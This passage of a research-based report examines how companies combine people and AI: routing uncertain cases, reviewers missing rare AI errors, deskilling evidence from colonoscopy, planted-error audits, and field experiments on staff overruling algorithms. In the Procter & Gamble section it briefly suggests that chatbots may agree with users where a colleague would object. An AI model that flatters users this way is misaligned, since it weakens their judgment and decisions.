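Routing beat the AI alone by 1.6 points and beat people who had the AI's help on every case by 2.6 points, and both differences were statistically significant. Nearly all the benefit came from deciding who should handle each case. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases made no significant difference, which makes sense because an estimate near 50% contains little information. When people had to decide every case, a three-level signal worked as well as the exact percentage.

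These participants made a different mistake from the radiologists. They gave the AI about the right weight but trusted their own evidence too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their slight neglect of the AI. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to advice. If so, a company would need to find out which problem its staff have before training them to correct it.

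The radiology data also support routing, although nobody has tried it on those cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign X-rays that might show an airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. If missing an opacity cost less than $100, the AI should read almost all the X-rays. If a miss was very costly, radiologists should be involved in about half and read most of those without seeing the AI's prediction.

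People can add less as models improve. Using the first-stage results, the fact-checking researchers predicted accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The AI alone would get 86.4% of statements right, people who saw its estimate on every case would get 83.0%, and routing would get 86.7%. With routing, people would still decide about one statement in seven, but they would be only slightly more accurate than the AI on those.

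These are predictions, and they assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. The same method had predicted the second-stage results to within 1.6 points. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand and traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database, so Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than its score. For work like this, a company might reasonably decide that a gain of 0.3 points does not justify paying people to check one case in seven. The decision could be quite different when staff know things the model doesn't, or when a single error can injure a patient.

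## Do reviewers notice rare errors, and do they stay skilled enough to?

Every arrangement that keeps a person in or on the loop depends on that person noticing when the AI is wrong. People are bad at this when errors are rare, and in one recent experiment participants usually felt confident in the AI's work even when they had missed an error. It is less clear whether relying on AI also causes people to deskill, or lose their own abilities. The best-known study found a decline, but later studies did not. Companies have several sensible ways to keep reviewers attentive and skilled, but researchers have tested few of them on people who check AI.

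### Why is reliable automation hard to supervise?

Psychologists described the problem decades before generative AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) dealt mainly with industrial plants that run continuous processes. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and both jobs get harder as the automation improves.

Experiments had already shown that even highly motivated people can pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that an alarm has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are". Reviewers could come to sign AI-written documents just as automatically.

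A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot redo the computer's work in the time available and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable, so an error that looks acceptable will get through.

Taking over from an automated system is difficult because skills fade without practice. People usually have to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience. The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training because they give operators the least practice.

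Bainbridge drew on earlier research and did not run an experiment. The half-hour limit may also be too pessimistic for someone who reads AI-written reports, since every page contains something new.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed later experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency means checking a machine too little because it usually works, and it arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias leads people to overlook problems the machine did not flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong. Experts were prone to both. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

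*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled physicians trained in AI literacy. A company should therefore not assume that a literacy course will make its reviewers reliable.

Making corrections easier may be more promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. A company discourages corrections if its reviewers can approve a document with one click but must write a justification to reject it.

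### How often does a reviewer meet an error?

Suppose an AI makes an error in 1% of its outputs and the errors are independent. The chance that 100 outputs contain at least one error is:

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

A reviewer who spots half of all errors will catch one in 0.5% of outputs, so the chance of finding at least one in the 100 is:

*1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%*

If this reviewer finds nothing, there is still about a 40% chance that the 100 outputs contain an error. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to check about 600 outputs. The same reviewer would have very different experiences with better and worse AI:

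| AI's error rate | Chance that 100 outputs contain an error | Chance that the reviewer finds one | Outputs checked per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99% | 99% | 20 |
| 1% | 63% | 39% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 5% | 2,000 |

The table assumes that the reviewer always spots half of the errors. But someone who finds one error in every 2,000 outputs has little reason to keep expecting errors, and will probably spot fewer than half.

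*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could also overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. It says that approving work without understanding it is meaningless, and proposes auditing whether people understand the AI-written work they are responsible for.

A reviewer with limited time may catch more errors by reading fewer outputs carefully. Suppose a reviewer can either skim 100 outputs and spot 20% of the errors, or read 40 carefully and spot 60%. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer would find an average of 0.20 errors by skimming and 0.24 by reading carefully. Careful reading also gives the company a better estimate of the error rate, but it leaves 60 outputs unread. Leaving outputs unread may be acceptable for early lists of molecules, but not for batch records.

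### What happened when people checked a coding agent?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice errors in an AI agent's work. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an obvious defect, which made an automatic check fail and display a comment about the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the check.

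Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code. Even so, they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Some participants ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. The defects also varied in difficulty, with participants resolving 75% in one task and 8% in another.

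Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this holds elsewhere, a company should choose reviewers who know the subject well, and worry if they start to lose that knowledge.

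The tasks were short, and the participants had not written the requirements themselves, so experienced developers working on their own software might do better. But the experiment was easier than most real reviewing in one way, because four of the six tasks contained a defect. Participants therefore had far more reason to be suspicious than someone whose AI is wrong 1% of the time.

### Errors that show up only in a trend

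A reviewer who reads every output carefully can still miss a pattern across them. In a case Sachin Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online, a quality team approved every risk grade an AI tool gave to a packaging site's deviations, although the tool had been trained on data from a sterile site. The fault became visible only when a periodic review compared several months of results.

This is one consultant's account and includes no figures, but a simple calculation shows why reviewers can notice errors in a trend that they would miss in individual reviews. If 10% of deviations at a typical site are high-risk, a single "medium" grade is unremarkable, but the chance of seeing no high-risk deviation among 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Such a result would be a good reason to have an expert regrade some of the deviations without seeing the tool's answer, though it would not prove that the tool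 was wrong, since a packaging site may really have fewer serious deviations.

Sánchez describes a similar problem with a sepsis warning model that hospitals were already using. When outside researchers tested the model, it scored only 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Routine use had not revealed how poorly it performed. A doctor can see that one warning was wrong, but cannot tell from a few patients how well the model works overall.

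Trend review therefore has some practical support, though not from a controlled test. Because it relies on comparing results, a company might not notice a fault that affected every site equally. Trend review also finds errors late, after people have acted on months of wrong grades. Software could shorten the delay by comparing sites every week, which would fit Bainbridge's advice to leave detecting rare events to automatic alarms.

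### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

The most widely discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

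Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to spot growths. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience. After the AI was introduced, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

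Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, so any extra adenomas doctors missed may have been mainly the less dangerous ones.

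This study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI or continue without it. Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

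The study's result is harder to interpret because even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before AI arrived. Their own searching may have got worse, with the AI making up for only part of the loss. Alternatively, workload or a change in patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues also acknowledge that chance may have exaggerated the drop at the centres with the highest initial rates, because unusually high results tend to fall back towards the average.

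van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, offer a less alarming interpretation. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may give more attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel lining. This becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply to this and other letters, the researchers described their own study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for better trials.

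### What did later studies find?

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

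| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Inexperienced doctors seemed to keep some of their improvement, but this gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, some of whom performed few examinations in the last phase. The results don't rule out a modest loss of skill among experienced doctors, but a drop as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely.

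The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once people no longer have the AI. A company's reviewers will usually be like the Polish doctors, with AI available most of the time. The AI also did not improve detection among the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

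The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports on a third study, in which Okumura and colleagues examined more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI. Doctors might have improved over the three years for other reasons.

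Bainbridge worried most about people who never learn to do the job by hand. The evidence about them is slightly reassuring but very thin. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better quality measures in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with AI, but it covered only six doctors.

The evidence neither shows nor rules out that AI generally makes experts less skilled. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the studies inconsistent. They also concern a visual skill that doctors use many times a week. A toxicologist who once wrote safety assessments and now edits AI drafts might lose a different kind of skill, and more slowly.

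### Planting errors

A company can plant known errors among the AI's outputs, count how many its reviewers catch, and remove the rest before they do harm. This measures attention directly, but a precise estimate requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20, the true detection rate could be from 27% to 73%. Catching 50 of 100 would narrow the range to about 40% to 60%. With one planted error in every 100 outputs, the reviewer would have to check 10,000 outputs to see 100 planted errors.

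Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. The closest thing to a test is the coding experiment, because its obvious defects reminded participants that the agent could be wrong. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but it suggests the effect of a reminder can wear off very quickly.

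Telling people what they missed may help more. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects participants resolved then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. Every participant received this feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting the system. A company that plants errors in AI output can reduce this risk by telling reviewers that it does so and revealing each planted error soon after the review. It should also count how many correct outputs reviewers reject, since more suspicious reviewers may reject more of them.

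### Counting corrections and timing reviews

Companies can more easily track what reviewers already do. In *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, an interview with O'Connell, the consultant Brice Dreamer recommends investigating when the correction rate falls to zero or review time drops suddenly. Dreamer says either change could mean that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking. *Human-In-The-Loop In AI Validation And Control* (Ballerini, 2026) suggests tracking how often reviewers override the AI and how many errors they detect. Both sources offer professional advice, and neither reports a test of whether such tracking improves reviews.

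The correction rate is ambiguous because it combines two unknowns:

*errors corrected per output = AI's error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches*

Five corrections in 1,000 outputs could mean that the AI made five errors and the reviewer caught them all, or that it made 50 and the reviewer caught one in ten. When errors are rare, even a correction rate of zero is weak evidence about the AI's accuracy or the reviewer's skill. If 1% of outputs contain an error and the reviewer spots half of them, there is a 37% chance that the reviewer will make no corrections in 200 outputs.

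Planting errors in the AI's work can help estimate how many real errors a reviewer misses. If the reviewer catches half of the planted errors and corrects five real ones, the AI probably made about ten, and five got through. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Obvious planted errors would make the reviewer look better, and the remaining risk look smaller, than they are.

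Some evidence links longer review time to catching errors. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But the longer time includes fixing the defect, so the difference does not prove that slower checking finds more defects. A company could exclude repair time by timing only the outputs that reviewers approve without changes.

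Typing and mouse activity would be a poor substitute. Participants who resolved silent defects spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Asking people how confident they felt was no better, but asking how thoroughly they had checked was more useful, because the same person tended to report more thorough checking on tasks where they caught the defect. People may answer less honestly, though, once their company uses the answers to judge them.

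### Working without AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly propose that doctors have scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, so that good results with AI cannot hide a decline in unaided skill.

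The Polish study gives reason to doubt that such practice is enough. After AI was introduced, doctors still performed 47% of examinations (648 of 1,382) without it. If the drop in detection was real, working without AI nearly half the time did not prevent it. Detection might have fallen further with less practice, but nobody has tested this by randomly assigning doctors to different amounts of practice.

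Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a hospital's AI helps that much, patients examined on days when staff practise without it receive worse care, so simulation would be the fairer way to practise. But Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of.

This remedy would be easier to try in drug discovery. Chemists could rank a random sample of compounds before seeing the model's ranking, and laboratory tests would later show which ranking was more accurate. If the chemists' unaided rankings got worse over the years but those of a comparable group working without the model did not, the company would have much better evidence of deskilling than the colonoscopy studies provide.

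## What have businesses found when staff work with AI or can overrule it?

In field experiments, staff who worked with AI often produced more or better work than staff who did not. The gains tended to be smaller for later results, such as clicks on an advertisement or software released. Managers who could overrule an algorithm lowered profit in one experiment, raised it in another and made no clear difference in a third. They helped most with new products and the products that earned the most money.

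### Experiments, company statements and staff estimates

Sanofi estimates that AI drafting cuts the time for clinical study reports by about 40%. It could test this with a field experiment that randomly assigns some reports to AI drafting and others to the usual process, then compares the hours spent and the errors left in. Without random assignment, managers may give AI the easier reports, or the keenest writers may be the first to use it, and either would make AI look better than it is.

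Asking staff how much AI helps them is not a good substitute for measuring its effect. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed people about how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to do so by 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they remembered earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. Its early look at some respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

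### New product ideas at Procter & Gamble

The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble tested AI on work that resembles the start of a drug project, when technical and commercial staff must agree on what is worth developing. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports on 791 of its professionals, who spent a day in 2024 developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing how people had produced them.

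The quality column gives the gain over one person without AI, in standard deviations:

| Who did the work | Quality | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. For people working alone, AI brought a gain of 0.37, which made their scores roughly 10% higher. The gain for pairs was smaller, about 0.15, and could be due to chance. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an outstanding proposal, but they were clearly ahead only of people working alone without AI.

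AI also made the two groups' proposals about equally technical, whereas without it researchers tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff market-focused ones. People who rarely worked on new products gained little from working with a colleague, but with AI they matched pairs that included someone more experienced.

Everyone wrote five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI did better at this choice, picking their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for people who had AI and 20% for a random pick. By a simple calculation, the 95% range for the 13-point difference between pairs without AI and people who had it is about 2 to 24 points. This comparison was not one of the two main questions the researchers had registered in advance, so the result needs to be repeated. As possible explanations, Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that a chatbot tends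 to agree with its user where a colleague would object, or that people understand an idea less well when AI helped to write it.

The ideas that AI users picked were still better on average, because AI had improved all five. That trade-off suits a company that can afford to develop several ideas better than a drug company that has to choose one target and spend years on it.

People who wrote proposals with AI were 9 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to reach the top 10%. Their lower confidence did not necessarily mean they checked the AI's work carefully, since many kept more than three-quarters of its sentences in their final proposals. In the coding experiment, people were usually confident in their work even when it contained a defect they had missed.

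Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute behind the research, and one of the researchers had been a paid consultant to the company. This is unlikely to have affected the scores, because the judges did not know who had used AI. A more important limit is that the scores are opinions about proposals produced in one day, and nobody knows which proposals would have sold.

### Advertisements made with an AI agent

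Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied both how people produced advertisements and how real customers responded to them. They recruited 2,234 people in the United States, who had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. Some worked with another person and others with an AI agent based on GPT-4o, which could chat, write text, choose pictures and generate new ones. The agent could do everything a human partner could except submit an advertisement, so a person had to submit each one.

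People working with the agent each produced 50% more advertisements than people working with a human partner. The total of 11,024 advertisements implies that each person with the agent submitted about 5.8, and each person in a human pair about 3.9. A human pair therefore produced about 7.7 in total, more than one person with the agent, so the agent replaced only part of a colleague's output in this task.

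Human pairs also had to agree before submitting, whereas a person working with the agent could decide alone. Some of the difference may come from this requirement rather than from the agent's help. Ju and Aral point out that they had no group of people working alone, so they could not measure how much the agent improved a person's work.

Independent raters scored the text higher when people wrote it with the agent, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, but scored the pictures higher when human pairs chose them, by about 0.1 points. The advertisements made with AI were also more alike, so a company that wanted to try many different approaches would get less variety than the number of advertisements suggests.

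Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Advertisements made with the agent performed about as well as those made by human pairs. The difference in click rates was close to zero, with a 95% range of roughly 6% lower to 4% higher by a rough calculation. Cost per click and reading time did not differ significantly either.

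The better text helped a little. Each extra point raters gave the text was associated with about 3.5% more clicks, so an advantage of 0.3 points would bring only about 1% more. A firm that looked only at the raters' scores would have expected a larger gain. Drug companies face a similar problem when they judge AI by how good a molecule or document looks, long before they know whether the medicine works.

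Researchers call such uneven results a "jagged frontier". The term comes from a 2023 experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some tasks and harmed their work on others. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the tasks AI can help with keep changing. Margondai and colleagues found that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it within one or two years. On a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65% and the best model 39% in late 2023, but models overtook the experts within about a year.

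AI's abilities are still uneven, but a firm cannot use an old experiment to find out where today's models are weak. Ju and Aral's participants worked in October 2024, so their result for pictures may already be out of date.

### Software developers, slower and then probably faster

Software development has the longest series of measurements, which shows how quickly such results become outdated. METR (2026) describes a trial from early 2025 in which 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 tasks they had to do anyway, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to make them faster.

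METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they no longer trust this method. The raw results now lean towards a gain:

| Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
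| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer results are consistent with AI making no difference, but they probably understate the gain, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

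Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, an average of 26%. If the developer keeps 20 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the measured average saving falls to 20%, and if the developer keeps out all 40, it falls to 10%. The researchers cannot correct for this unless they know which tasks are missing and how much time AI would have saved on them.

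METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven away developers who would have accepted working without AI at the higher rate. Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they did something else while an AI agent worked on it. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

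A company that waits too long to test AI could run into the same problem. Once its chemists or medical writers refuse to work without AI, the company can no longer find out what they would have achieved alone. This is easiest to measure before everyone has access.

One way around the problem is to give everyone the same task and compare two AI models, rather than AI with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this method. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models, and the researchers randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, both from Anthropic. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

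Nobody could improve this result by picking suitable tasks. But it covers only one task and compares one model with another, so it doesn't directly show how people would have done without AI. It also doesn't show how much the people added.

### When reviewers become the bottleneck

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that coding assistants and AI agents both increased the amount of coding people did, but that firms' software output rose by less. They used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, project tickets and calendar entries. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, the researchers could compare changes at firms that had just adopted it with changes at firms that had not.

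Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall with agents to code review, in which a colleague checks each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that developers using AI write much more code, but the amount of new software they release doesn't rise as much.

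Suppose developers write 100 changes a week and reviewers can check 120. If AI helps developers write 150, the firm can still release only the 120 that reviewers check. Developers write 50% more changes, but the firm releases only 20% more, and 30 changes join the queue every week. If each change also takes a ninth longer to review, reviewers can check only 108 a week, and the increase in releases falls to 8%.

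Firms chose when to adopt AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. A firm might buy AI just as it takes on harder projects, which would also lengthen reviews. The explanation is still plausible, and it would apply to a medicines factory whose quality unit has to approve every AI-written procedure.

The longer reviews are not simply waste, because reviewers who return more changes may be catching more errors.

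### Buyers who overruled an algorithm on car parts

The experiments so far tested what AI adds to people's work. Retailers have instead measured, in money, what people add to an algorithm's decisions about stock and prices.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a US car parts retailer. The retailer's software flagged products that were selling badly so that stores could free the shelf space. Its buyers, or merchants, could overrule the software and keep a product, and did so more than half the time.

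George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a 12-month test of these overrides on more than 30,000 products. Some stores followed the buyers' decisions, while other stores, chosen at random, followed the software. The buyers did not need to change how they worked, because the researchers changed only whether a store followed the buyers' decisions.

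Overall, the buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They lowered it on established and declining products, which made up most of the range, but raised it by more than 23% on new products whose sales were still growing.

The researchers think this happened because the software had no sales history for a new product, while the buyers could talk to suppliers. Car dealers do most repairs while a car is under warranty and buy their parts from the manufacturers. A parts supplier therefore learns early which parts fail, before ordinary shops sell any. The researchers found in interviews that buyers and suppliers constantly exchanged such information.

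This is good evidence that people know things that are missing from the data, but it also shows that this advantage can be narrow. The buyers overruled the software on thousands of products for which they apparently had no information beyond what the software already used. A drug company could look for the same pattern by comparing its chemists' overrides on a new class of molecules with their overrides on a class that appears often in the model's data.

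### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

A later experiment at a spare parts chain found the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants change the sales forecast that software used to work out what stock each store should hold. Profitability was 4.92% higher than when the chain used the software without human intervention.

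The results may differ because the buyers had different roles. In the earlier experiment, they replaced the software's decision with their own. In the later one, they contributed what they knew about demand and left the calculation to the software. But this explanation is a guess, because no one has randomly assigned the same buyers to both roles and the experiments differed in other ways.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele show in a web appendix that a person's change to a forecast improves it only if the change goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the original error. If the software predicts sales of 100 and the true figure is 80, a merchant who cuts the forecast by 15 reduces the error from 20 to 5, but one who cuts it by 50 makes it 30 too low.

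Over many forecasts, let *e* be the software's error and *m* the merchant's change. Leaving aside any constant bias, the spread of the errors after the change is:

*var(e + m) = var(e) + var(m) + 2 cov(e, m)*

The second term is the noise that merchants add, because two changes that should be the same rarely are. The third is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Their changes reduce the spread only if:

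*cov(e, m) < −½ var(m)*

Even a merchant with real knowledge can therefore add more noise than that knowledge removes. In this experiment, however, the merchants' changes cancelled about 4,130 of the variance and added about 2,361, for a net reduction of about 1,768.

They did not clear it everywhere. The 24 merchants looked after 17,476 products, which the researchers ranked by how much gross margin each had earned the year before:

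| Products, by rank | Share of gross margin | Effect of merchants' changes on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 62% | Largest gain |
| Next 10% | 21% | About half as large a gain |
| Next 10% | 8% | Small gain |
| Next 30% | 6% | No clear effect |
| Next 30% | 3% | Small loss |
| Bottom 10% | 0.2% | No clear effect |

The top fifth of products accounted for about 97% of the total benefit. The researchers calculated that if merchants had changed forecasts only for the top 30%, the chain would have gained about 7% more than it did from changes across the whole range, and merchants would have had far fewer products to review. In practice, merchants changed the forecasts for 79% of established products with low margins and 82% of those with high margins.

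New products again gained the most. Merchants' changes cut the average squared forecasting error by about 61% for growing products, but made almost no difference for established ones. The growing group had only 521 products, so its estimate is less precise.

Merchants also raised profit for established products with high margins. Their forecasts for these products seem to have improved too, though this is less certain. The researchers caution that a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily increase profit. For example, running out of a profitable part may cost much more than storing one too many.

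### Blocking only the bad overrides

The online fashion retailer Zalando used software to evaluate people's overrides. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two field experiments there. Three of the four researchers worked for the company.

An algorithm sets each product's discount in each country every week. Category managers, who follow fashion trends closely, can replace the algorithm's discount only with a larger one, which must be the same in every country. Other managers then approve these changes in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country, so they don't review individual prices.

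To see which overrides were worth keeping, the researchers used the company's existing predictions of profit margin. Software estimated the margin at the algorithm's price and at the manager's price, then ranked the overrides by the difference. The first experiment covered the lower-ranked half of the overrides, on about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, the company randomly chose which of these overrides to apply as usual and which to secretly block.

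Blocking the managers' overrides raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65%, and increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is probably so large because many of these products had been earning little or losing money at the managers' prices. Even so, the managers were clearly giving away more in discounts than they gained in sales.

The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their quality. On the products that managers had tried to reprice, prices were 14% higher and revenue was 38% lower, but overall profit did not change significantly. Blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit. Blocking the worse-ranked half seemed to raise it, as in the first experiment, but this time the result could have been due to chance.

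Zalando could therefore do better by having software check staff overrides and block those it predicts will lose money than by treating all overrides alike. This reverses the confidence threshold, which sends a model's uncertain cases to a person.

It is less clear that a drug company should copy this. Zalando used a separate profit forecast to judge overrides and learned within days whether the forecast was right. If a factory used the same model to grade a vial and then assess the inspector's objection, the model could repeat its mistake. Blocking an override is also much riskier when the person is trying to stop something dangerous than when they want to cut the price of boots.

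Two weeks may also be too short to judge a fashion retailer's prices, because a coat that does not sell at the higher price may need a larger discount at the end of the season. The experiments measured the effect on profit during the test, which could be larger than the effect over a product's whole life.

### Which outcomes did the experiments measure?

The experiments measured speed, quality and profit, but none of them measured all three:

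| Experiment | Comparison | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | With AI or without it | Judges' scores after one day |
| Ju and Aral | AI partner or human partner | Number of advertisements, ratings, clicks and cost |
| METR's developer trials | With AI or without it | Time per task |
| Car parts: removing products | Buyers' overrides or software alone | Profit over 12 months |
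| Spare parts: changing forecasts | Merchants' changes or software alone | Profit and forecast accuracy |
| Zalando | Managers' overrides or software alone | Prices, sales, revenue and profit for about two weeks |

No experiment in the table compared people alone, AI alone and the two together, so none could establish synergy. The Procter & Gamble and METR experiments did not test AI alone, and the retail ones tested the software alone but not people working without it. These field results therefore cannot be compared directly with the laboratory averages, in which people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone.

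The retail software also did a much narrower job than today's AI agents do. It predicted sales or set prices, and people could overrule it with one clear decision. The generative AI used by Procter & Gamble's staff and Ju and Aral's participants was more flexible, but it dates from 2024. The size of each effect is therefore a poor guide to what a company would find now. The pattern of the overrides is more likely to last, because it depends on whether people have information that the system lacks.

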